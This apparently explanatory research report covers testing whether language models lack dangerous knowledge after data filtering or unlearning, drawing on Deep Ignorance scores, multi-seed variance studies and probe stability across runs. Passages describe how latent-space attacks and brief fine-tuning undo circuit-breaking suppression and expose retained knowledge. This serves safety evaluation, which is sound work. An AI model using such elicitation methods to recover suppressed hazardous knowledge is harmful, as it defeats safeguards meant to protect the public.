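# Variation between training seeds and the threshold for showing that a model lacks knowledge

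## Testing whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge of the world from the documents in its training data. Developers sometimes want a model to lack knowledge of a subject, most often because the subject is dangerous. They can leave the relevant documents out of the training data (data filtering), or train on everything and then try to remove the knowledge (unlearning). Either way, someone has to check that the knowledge is missing, and this check is called an absence test.

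Ignorance is a more robust safeguard than refusal because users can talk a model out of refusing in many ways. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, gives an example in the blog post for *Deep Ignorance*, its study of data filtering. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

Showing that a model lacks a fact is harder than showing that it has it. A model that fails to produce the fact may lack it, or may have learned in training to withhold it. A model that does lack the fact will still answer some questions about it correctly, so a tester cannot require a score of zero and has to find out what a model without the fact would score.

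### The steps of an absence test

The tester first defines the target knowledge, meaning the facts or skill that the model may lack. "Biology" is too broad if the concern is making viruses more transmissible, because the developer will usually want the model to keep its school-level biology.

Next, the tester computes a score for the tested model, where a higher score means more evidence of knowledge. The simplest score is accuracy on exam questions. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier that the tester trains to read information from the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer). A probe can detect information that doesn't appear in the model's output. The tester can also try to bring out hidden knowledge by prompting or further training, which is called elicitation, and use the accuracy afterwards as the score.

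The tester then computes the same score on control models, also called "never-exposed" models, which are trained like the tested model but never on the target knowledge. Controls must go through the same elicitation as the tested model, because elicitation can add knowledge. Further training on virology papers, for instance, may teach virology to a model that knew none, and only a control shows how much of the final score came from the elicitation.

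The tester uses the control scores to set a threshold, above which the test counts the knowledge as present, and compares the tested model's score with it. A careful tester also runs the test on an exposed model, one whose training data is known to have included the target knowledge. If the exposed model also scores below the threshold, a low score from the tested model is very weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

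One control is not enough because training involves chance, so never-exposed models do not all score alike. A pretraining run, one complete training of a base model, starts from random weights and takes the documents in a shuffled order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. With a different seed, the same code and data produce a different model. Developers can also vary the choices one at a time. For example, EleutherAI has published versions of its small model Pythia-160m that differ from the original only in the seed for the initial weights. A single control gives one score from the range that never-exposed models of that design can get, and it does not show the tester how wide that range is.

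### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a score above the threshold from a model that lacks the knowledge, and a miss is a score below the threshold from a model that has it.

If the threshold is too low, models that lack the knowledge will fail the test. A developer who has filtered the data properly may then discard additional useful text in the hope of passing, and will eventually have good reason to ignore the test. A threshold that is too high allows models to pass when they still have the knowledge. If such a model's weights are public, the error is permanent because nobody can recall the copies.

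Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the tester needs a score that differs more between exposed and never-exposed models than it does among never-exposed models. One model of each kind is enough for a rough first estimate of the difference between the groups. Measuring the variation among never-exposed models requires several of them, which few studies of missing knowledge have had.

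### A worked case: *Deep Ignorance*

The largest published models that come close to such controls are probably the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to know whether filtering could make a model lastingly ignorant of knowledge related to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge. It is a public benchmark of 1,273 four-choice questions that subject experts wrote on topics such as dual-use virology and reverse genetics.

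Every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion, the annealing stage, contained a larger share of scientific papers and instruction-following examples. The baseline model trained on all of this data. To filter the data for the other models, the researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the target subjects, then flagged every document containing two or more of them. The strong filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the web text and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same for the web text, but in the annealing stage a trained classifier rechecked the flagged documents, and only 4.96% of the annealing documents were deleted. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining data so that all models trained for equally long.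 According to the model card for the baseline, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, all other training settings were identical.

The baseline is therefore an exposed model in the sense above. The filtered models are close to never-exposed, but how close is uncertain. The blocklist caught 98% of the labelled test documents on the target subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much it caught in the real training data. Even small amounts of missed text can matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from French phrases scattered through English documents.

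The 25% expected from guessing among four choices is too low a threshold for the full benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%, higher than either filtered model.

To get rid of such shortcuts the researchers showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions. All three picked the right answer for 405 questions. The researchers set those aside and kept the remaining 868. They also ran a second format, the cloze format, in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The tester computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and takes the most probable one. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The scores reported by O'Brien and colleagues are:

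| | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |

On the 868 cleaned questions, the two filtered models still score nine or ten percentage points above guessing, which is too much to be luck. Guessing would get 217 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of about 13, and the filtered models got 301 and 294. A 25% threshold would count both models as having the knowledge the researchers tried to remove, and a 45% threshold would count the unfiltered model as lacking it. A usable threshold has to lie in the 8.5-point gap between 34.68%, the higher of the two filtered scores, and 43.20%, the unfiltered model's score.

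### Why ignorant models beat guessing

Part of the surplus probably comes from shortcuts that survived the cleaning. The researchers removed a question only if all three models got it right from the choices alone, so a question stayed in if even one model missed it. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the remaining shortcuts. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three at answering without the question, was right 54.67% of the time, or on about 696 questions. Subtracting the 405 that all three got right leaves 291, or 33.5% of the 868 questions in the cleaned set. The filtered models score almost exactly that when they see the question. The comparison is loose, because Llama 3.3 70B is ten times larger and its training data was not filtered for biology, so its guesses may draw on real knowledge. The same subtraction gives about 29% and 27% for the other two models, so all three still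 beat 25% on the cleaned set without seeing the question.

General knowledge is a second likely source. The filtered models kept most of their knowledge of ordinary biology, and someone who knows how viruses copy themselves can rule out an implausible answer about a particular virus without having read a paper on it.

Practice with the multiple-choice format can also raise scores slightly. O'Brien and colleagues trained the weak-filter model and the baseline on an additional 98,764 blocklist-filtered multiple-choice documents. The weak-filter model rose from 33.87% to 35.83%, and the baseline rose by about the same amount. The researchers concluded that the filtered model scores low because it lacks the knowledge, not because the format is unfamiliar. This seems right, but since practice alone can add about two percentage points, a model that had this practice is not comparable to a control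 that didn't.

Some elicitation attempts raised scores in ways that look even less like knowledge. A latent-space attack adds an optimized disturbance to the model's internal activations to push it toward correct answers. These attacks worked surprisingly well on the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions, and the researchers suspect that the disturbance triggered general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They also mixed deliberately false biology documents into the annealing data, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. Since false documents cannot teach true facts, they again guess that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting the test.

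In the cloze column, by contrast, the filtered models score 24.44% and 26.77%, so chance would have been a fair estimate of how a model without the knowledge scores. Rathi and Radford got a similar result on another subject. They filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and their largest filtered models scored around chance on multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical exams. Whether never-exposed models beat guessing therefore depends on the questions and the format, and probably on the model. A tester can't know in advance which case applies, but can find out by measuring controls.

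### Low scores from models that know

Circuit breaking gives another reason to distrust guessing level as a target. Developers apply this suppression method after training, and it scrambles the model's internal activations whenever the target subject comes up. EleutherAI lists the unfiltered model with circuit breaking at 29.49% on the 868 questions, several points below the filtered models. Going by that score alone, the model trained on unfiltered data would seem to know less than the filtered ones.

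When O'Brien and colleagues trained the circuit-broken model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons, the suppression quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores did not change under the same treatment. The Wikipedia text could not have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, so it must have had the knowledge all along, and a test that only scored its answers would have missed this. In EleutherAI's list of scores, every model under 33% on these questions has had circuit breaking. A threshold near 25% would therefore exclude the models that lack the knowledge and wrongly count some circuit-broken models as lacking it. These results support trying to elicit the knowledge before scoring, and putting the controls through the same procedure.

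### One run for each filter

Each of these scores, however, comes from one model. O'Brien and colleagues report no filtered model trained with more than one seed, and the model card lists a single model for each combination of filters. The conference version of the study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), has the same scores. The researchers ran the prompt-based and latent-space attacks three times each and the fine-tuning attacks four times. The error bars in their plots show how much the results varied between attacks on the same trained model, but they don't show how a second pretraining run would have turned out. The obvious reason for the single runs is the cost of compute, as the pretraining for the project already took a contract worth $476,000.

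The strong-filter and weak-filter models may not be independent samples. Their web text went through the same filter, and EleutherAI lists only one checkpoint from the end of the web-text stage with that filter. Both models most likely continue from that checkpoint and differ only in the last 50 billion tokens of training. If so, the gap of less than a point between their scores is weak evidence that models lacking the knowledge generally score alike.

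Some of the published score differences do not match the strength of the filters. The model card covers four combinations of the strong and weak filters across the two training stages. (Its scores differ slightly from those above: the strong-filter model has 35.37% there rather than 34.68%.) When the web text is filtered in the same way, the stricter filter in the annealing stage should give the lower score. On the 868 questions it gives the higher score both times, 35.37% against 33.99% and 36.75% against 35.25%. In the cloze format, the scores fall in the expected order. Removing more science text may have some side effect on multiple-choice answers, or the gap of about a point and a half may be chance. One run for each combination is not enough to tell which.

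How to interpret another model on the card depends on how far the filtered models' scores would move under another seed. This model's filter was much more lenient, removing only 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, and the model scores 38.02%. If ignorant models of this design differ by half a point from seed to seed, 38.02% is well above their range and the lenient filter let knowledge through. If they differ by three or four points, an ignorant model could also have scored 38.02%, and even the unfiltered model's 42.97% is less clearly above what an ignorant model could score.

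## How behaviour differs between pretraining runs

O'Brien and colleagues trained each filtered model only once, but other groups have trained the same model several times with different seeds and published how much the copies differ. These groups did not build the copies as never-exposed controls, and their benchmarks cover ordinary abilities rather than dangerous knowledge. Their results still give a fair idea of how much chance in training affects a score, which depends heavily on the kind of score.

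### The multi-seed releases

MultiBERTs (2022) has the most seeds for a single design, with 25 runs of BERT-base, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) released ten runs of GPT-2 in two sizes (124 million and 355 million parameters).

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends Pythia, EleutherAI's family of small open models, with nine new training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. Every run trains for 143,000 steps on the same 300 billion tokens. The seed changes the initial weights and how the training code shuffles documents and packs them into sequences.

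*DataDecide* (2025), by Magnusson and colleagues, has fewer seeds but far more datasets. To find out whether small models can be used to predict which dataset will produce the best larger model, the researchers trained models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. They used three seeds for each combination, which makes 75 runs at the largest size. Some of the smaller runs are incomplete. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which reuses the suite, reports that the released 750-million-parameter models stop at about 41% of their planned tokens.

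The largest models trained with many seeds are the ten 7-billion-parameter models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), each trained on 210 billion tokens. The runs differed only in their initial weights, so the reported figures may understate how much results vary when the data order changes too. The team published the scores but not the models, so nobody else can test whether the models lack a given piece of knowledge.

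### Similar averages, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested their fifty runs on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Runs of the same size ended up with similar accuracy, with two exceptions. But every model scored at about guessing level on four of the benchmarks, so the similarity is informative only for the other four, which cover easy science questions, everyday physics and predicting the last word of a passage.

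The picture changes when the comparison is answer by answer. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Between runs that differed only in the seed, kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test with answers spread evenly over the options, p_e is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to a p_o of 0.625. Two such models would choose different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

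Averages can be stable despite this because most of the changes cancel. Suppose two runs disagree on 375 of 1,000 questions, and in 300 of those cases exactly one run is right. If each run is equally likely to be the right one, independently for each question, their totals will typically differ by about √300, or 17 questions, which is less than two percentage points.

Agreement between runs, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models could do very little. The researchers suspect that at this point all the runs preferred the same wrong answers. By step 10,000 kappa had fallen to about 0.5, and it stayed there until the end. Over the same period each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final ones, so the runs settled on different answers. In a test of whether a model lacks knowledge, a correct reply to one question is therefore weak evidence either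 way, because another seed could easily have changed it.

Measures of gender bias varied much more than accuracy. One measure counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, and another counts how often it prefers male words. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to poor measurement (small benchmarks, badly written items) rather than real differences in bias between the runs. That is plausible, but anyone setting a threshold on such a score still has to allow for the spread, whatever its source.

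The two exceptions on accuracy were both 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4. Their training loss spiked, their performance suddenly dropped, and they finished more than two standard deviations below the average for their size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two runs without using any benchmark, because the probabilities they give to text are much further from those of the other seeds. Only two of the fifty runs failed, but both were among the ten at the largest size.

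### Spread on individual benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues are the best source of numbers, and the table gives ten of their results for the 7-billion-parameter models. The seed standard deviation is an average over 21 points in training, and the mean score is from the end of training. The last column gives the standard error from the choice of questions, which is their 95% confidence interval divided by 1.96. All scores are in percentage points.

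| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Mean score | Seed standard deviation | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | cause and effect, two choices | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 164 | 11.89 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science, multiple choice | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| PIQA | everyday physics, two choices | 1,838 | 76.93 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
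| Natural Questions | factual questions, free answer | 3,610 | 16.43 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | mixed reasoning | 6,511 | 29.10 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | trivia, free answer | 11,313 | 42.69 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU, letter format | exam questions, answer A to D | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze format | the same, answer in words | 14,042 | 37.47 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

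The two smallest benchmarks vary most, as expected. At the end of training, HumanEval varies more than the table indicates, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points on a mean of 11.89.

Size is not the whole explanation, though. TriviaQA has more questions than HellaSwag and about twice the spread. The last column helps to show why. Let p_i be the probability, over all possible seeds, that a run answers question i correctly, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. If a new seed changed each answer independently of the others, the variance of the score over N questions would be

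(1/N²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ≤ p̄(1 − p̄)/N

and the right-hand side is the square of the standard error. So the last column is a ceiling on the seed standard deviation, as long as answers change independently. Six of the ten results are well below it. The two factual benchmarks with free answers are about level with it. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU in letter format exceed it by more than half, so on those two, many answers must rise or fall together within a run.

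For MMLU, the likely reason is the letter format. After 210 billion tokens, these models still scored about 25% in that format, which is chance level, and a guessing model that happens to favour "B" gains or loses on many questions at once. Adding questions would not remove this variation. The cloze format has no letters to favour, and its standard deviation at the end of training was 0.12 points, against 0.49 for the letter format. This is another reason to prefer cloze questions in an absence test, at least with models of this size. The advantage may not last with more training. A 13-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for longer suddenly learned the letter format at around 800 billion tokens, and from then on it scored higher in that format than in cloze.

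Madaan and colleagues also compared accuracy with a continuous score, the probability that the model puts on an answer. They divided each mean by its standard deviation across seeds, and this ratio was much higher for the continuous score on every benchmark they compared. On ARC-Challenge, it was 382 for the continuous score and 46 for accuracy. These ratios overstate the benefit for an absence test, because the mean includes what a model would get by guessing. From their figures, the continuous score on ARC-Challenge is about 26 standard deviations above guessing, and accuracy is about 17. By this measure, accuracy does better than the continuous score on HellaSwag (roughly 390 against 225) and on MMLU in cloze format (about 100 against 50). A smaller spread across seeds doesn't help if the gap between exposed and never-exposed models shrinks with it.

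### Whether larger models vary less

Most pretraining studies that check variation between seeds do so with their smallest model. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two datasets. They scored the models on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mean scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. The gap between the datasets is about three standard deviations, and every run on the better dataset beat every run on the other. Five seeds per group were therefore enough to separate two quite similar groups when scores were averaged over 22 tasks.

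The researchers ran this check only at 400 million parameters because of the cost, so applying the result to larger models assumes that the spread does not grow with size. The best evidence on that point comes from *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared four ways of selecting training data from each of two datasets, with three seeds for each of the eight combinations, at both 1.34 billion and 3.33 billion parameters.

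The standard deviation varies widely between individual groups. On the average of seven tasks, it is 0.03 points for one group of 3.33-billion-parameter models and 0.34 for another. Pooling the variances of the eight groups gives more usable standard deviations of 0.40 points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.21 at 3.33 billion. If the true spread were the same at both sizes and the scores were normally distributed, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. On the average of the four tasks that the data selection did not target, the standard deviation also falls, from 0.76 points to 0.37.

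Madaan and colleagues also report 7-billion-parameter results for four of the benchmarks, including SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, so three model sizes can be roughly compared. The figures are standard deviations across seeds, in percentage points. They are pooled over the eight groups for the two smaller sizes and taken at the end of training for the largest.

| Benchmark | 1.34 billion | 3.33 billion | 7 billion |
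|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| PIQA | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| SocialIQA | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The spread on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA falls at each step, while on ARC-Challenge it falls and then rises. The last column isn't strictly comparable, because its models trained on different data for three times as many tokens and differed from one another only in their initial weights. The spread of averages probably shrinks with size, at least from 1 to 3 billion parameters, but not reliably enough for a tester to estimate a larger model's spread by scaling down a small model's. Both failed runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest of the five sizes, which is a further reason for caution.

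Some scores vary a lot even in models of this size. Scores on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage, had a standard deviation of 1.13 points across three of the 3.33-billion-parameter models when Kim and colleagues asked the questions directly. With five worked examples in the prompt, the standard deviation across the same three models was 7.83 points, although the mean hardly changed. The cause may again be a tendency to favour one answer, this time "yes" or "no". The spread depends on the test procedure as well as the model, so a tester who measures it with one prompt cannot assume that it holds for another.

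Grammar scores also vary between seeds, and a narrow category can vary much more than a broad average. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten ordinary benchmarks, a range of half a point. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, they scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3. In the BLiMP category for words like "any" and "ever", which fit only in certain sentences, they scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5, a range of eight points.

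These figures are smoothed, because each run's score is an average over six checkpoints (saved states of the model) from the second half of training. Single checkpoints can vary much more. In one of the longer runs, the BLiMP score fell from 79.5 to 64.4 between 84 billion and 100 billion tokens, while the average on the ordinary benchmarks rose by more than two points.

### How little three seeds can show

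These studies usually use three seeds, which is too few to estimate spread reliably. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. In about one case in ten, three runs will give a standard deviation less than a third of the true one. The spread of 0.03 points in one of the groups above is therefore weak evidence that scores vary little between seeds. Five runs narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the measured value, and ten runs to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

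Three seeds are also likely to miss an occasional failed run. If one run in five goes wrong, as at the largest size in *PolyPythias*, three runs will all look normal about half the time. If one in 25 goes wrong, as across all fifty runs in that paper, three runs will all look normal 88% of the time.

Many small groups of runs can be pooled to estimate variation. The 25 groups of three at 1 billion parameters in *DataDecide* could together estimate a common standard deviation to within about 25%, provided that the spread is the same for every dataset. A developer who already trains many model variants could pool runs in a similar way. This would measure ordinary variation but would not replace never-exposed controls, because the average score of a model that lacks the knowledge would still be unknown.

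### How predictions drift apart and come back together

Benchmarks look at a few thousand answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked instead at the full set of probabilities that a model gives to the next token. They compared seeds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one model's probabilities predict another's, which is zero when the two are identical. For a context s, Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as

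conv(s) = −E[ KL( p_θ(· | s) ‖ p_θ′(· | s) ) ]

where θ and θ′ are two models drawn at random from those that different seeds would produce. Higher values mean more similar predictions.

The measure avoids a problem with simpler ones such as correlation. Two untrained models give nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions are almost the same. Yet the correlation between their predictions is close to zero, because the small variations in probability are noise.

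The researchers found four phases. At first, all models assign nearly equal probability to every word. Their predictions then become sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, and finally slowly become more alike again. A likely explanation for the middle phases is that models first learn how common each word is, which is the same for every seed, and only later learn to use the context, which they can do in different ways.

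Seeds of larger models converge again faster in the last phase, and those of the smallest models never do. Fehlauer and colleagues take this to suggest that a model needs a certain size to learn a stable distribution. A small model may be unable to fit everything in its training data, so each seed ends up with different compromises, and more training does not push them towards a common solution. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the kappa results, in which models of up to 410 million parameters never moved back towards agreement.

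Frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of" also reconverge faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. This makes absence tests harder, because dangerous knowledge tends to involve rare technical terms, where seeds agree least. Never-exposed models could disagree even more on those terms, because they have seen so little text that would constrain their predictions, though nobody has measured this here.

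### What to expect from an absence test

Answers to individual questions vary most between runs. Small models that differ only in the seed may disagree on more than a third of them. Scores on small question sets and narrow categories vary less, though the spread can still reach several points. Scores on larger sets can vary as much if they are sensitive to a bias across a run's answers, such as favouring one letter. Averages over many questions or tasks are the most stable, often to within half a point, apart from the occasional failed run. Probes are needed to test whether information inside the model is as stable as these averages.

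In *Deep Ignorance*, the lenient-filter model scored 38.02% on 868 questions and the strong-filter model scored 35.37%. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.6 points. Across all the benchmarks of Madaan and colleagues, the seed standard deviation was between 0.4 and 1.6 times that error. If the same range holds here, it would be between about 0.6 and 2.6 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times as large, or 0.9 to 3.7 points. The observed gap of 2.65 points could therefore be anywhere from less than one to nearly three standard deviations. The unfiltered model's lead of 7.6 points is at least two standard deviations, so that difference is probably real. Only more runs of the filtered models could show whether the gap between them is real too.

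## How probe results differ between pretraining runs

Probe results can differ between pretraining runs even when benchmark averages are stable. Probes trained separately on each run reach similar accuracy, but the directions, neurons and features behind that accuracy differ so much between runs that a probe trained on one model will often fail on another.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, a tester starts with labelled text, for example sentences in which every word has a tag such as noun or verb. The tester runs the text through the model and records the activations at one or more layers. In BERT-base, the activations for each word at each layer form a vector h of 768 numbers. The tester then trains a small classifier to predict the tag from h, leaving the model unchanged, and scores the classifier on new text.

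Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe has a single direction w in the space of activations, and it predicts yes if the dot product of w with the activation vector h is above a cut-off. Probes for more labels use more directions, which together span a subspace. Pretraining with a new seed can change the probe's accuracy, the layer where it works best, the direction w, and the neurons or features that contribute most to the result.

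A probe with enough freedom can learn to match even random activations to the right labels. Its score then reflects its own training and not the model's knowledge. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, therefore penalised complex probes, and van der Wal and colleagues used the same method for *PolyPythias*. Training minimises the codelength, which is the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels with the help of the probe:

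L = −E_θ∼β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x) ] + KL(β ‖ γ)

Here θ is the probe's weights, β is the distribution of those weights after training, and γ is a prior that favours weights near zero. The first term is the codelength of the labels given the probe, and the second is the codelength of the probe itself. Both teams divided the total codelength by its value for the same model before pretraining. A low ratio means pretraining has made the labels much easier to read from the activations.

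### Similar scores, unrelated directions

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on their fifty runs for seven linguistic tasks: parts of speech, syntactic dependencies, semantic tags, named entities, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), sentiment and topic. Each probe learned a weighted average of the layers, so the researchers didn't have to choose a layer in advance. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

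The scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000, and then mostly stayed level, except in the smaller models. The codelength ratio also settled around step 10,000. Its final value was similar at every model size for syntactic tasks, but for semantic tasks such as named entities it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the models above 100 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds.

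This is probably right for probe scores, but a tester can't take a standard deviation from the study, because it shows the spread only as shaded bands around its curves. The study also reports very high correlations (0.99 for macro-F1 and 0.98 for the codelength ratio), but these are between the training curves of different model sizes. Any two models that start with no knowledge of grammar and end with a lot will have similar curves, so the correlations are little help in estimating how far apart two seeds end up.

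The study also measured subspace angles between probes from successive checkpoints of the same run. An angle of 0° means that two probes use the same subspace, and 90° means that their subspaces have nothing in common. The angles fell to around 20° by the end of training, so the subspace was changing less from one checkpoint to the next. They don't show whether two seeds arrived at the same directions, because no angle compares different runs.

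Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared seeds using five of the MultiBERTs runs. They trained 2,610 probes, covering nine tasks and 58 checkpoints per run. Macro-F1 differed only slightly between seeds, but the subspaces of probes for the same task at the same step were consistently more than 80° apart between seeds. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually within about four degrees of a right angle, so the probes' directions were almost unrelated.

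The original training data was not public, so the researchers had to retrain the early part of each run on a similar corpus, starting from the same initial weights. The directions in the retrained models were around 60° from those in the originals, closer than in models trained on the same data with different seeds. The initial weights seem to affect the directions more than small changes in the data do.

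### Neurons and features across seeds

Individual neurons recur even less reliably. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed only in the seed. For each neuron i in one model, they looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. Some correlation will turn up by luck among so many candidates, so they subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer:

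ϱ_i = (1/|M|) Σ_m ( max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij )

Here M is the set of other models, ρ_ij is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation with element j of the mixed version. In the 355-million-parameter model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160m. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, but a neuron with a close match in one of the other runs usually had one in all of them.

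The few neurons that recur seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse, and that over 80% of them still recurred at later checkpoints. One of the recurring neurons found by Gurnee and colleagues is active in medical text, so the recurring neurons may include some for broad subjects. A tester probably couldn't rely on that for a narrow subject. If a probe uses only a few neurons chosen in one model, the neurons in the same positions in another model will probably respond to something else.

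Neurons also tended to have their closest match at a similar depth in the other models. This is indirect evidence that the best layer for a probe does not change much between seeds.

Many researchers now work with features instead of neurons. They get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Training the autoencoder adds another source of variation. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. By this definition, two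 autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160m and 30% on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. With nine autoencoders on Pythia-160m, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

These percentages depend on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Overlap was lower with bigger dictionaries and higher with longer training, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries of that type had found more than 90% of features in common. None of this variation comes from pretraining, so if a tester compares single features in two models, a mismatch could come from the models or from the autoencoders.

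The unstable features may matter less than one might expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. As a group, however, they reflect recurring subspaces that different autoencoders divide up differently. The probe results on BERT fit a similar explanation, in which every run contains the same information but in different coordinates.

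### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Suppose that models A and B contain exactly the same information, but that B's activations are a rotated version of A's, so that h_B = R h_A for some rotation R. If w is a good probe for A, then Rw is an equally good probe for B, because

(Rw)·h_B = (Rw)·(R h_A) = w·h_A

A tester who trains a new probe on B will get a direction close to Rw and the same accuracy. If the tester reuses w on B instead, the probe computes w·(R h_A), which is almost unrelated to w·h_A when R is an arbitrary rotation in hundreds of dimensions. Probe accuracy can therefore be stable between runs even though the probe directions differ.

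The idea that runs differ by a rotation seems to be partly right, although real models are not exact rotations of each other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested it on nine of the Pythia-70m runs. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run and measured how well it rebuilt the activations of the others, using explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Without any correction, explained variance was between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer on. McCann then fitted a single rotation to each pair of runs, using their activations on the same text, and explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

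The high scores after rotation may only show that the main axes of variation line up. On a tiny toy model, McCann found that random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations also scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A stricter check is whether a feature is active on the same words in both runs. On this check, the average correlation rose from between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so a rotation explains a good part, but far from all, of the difference between seeds.

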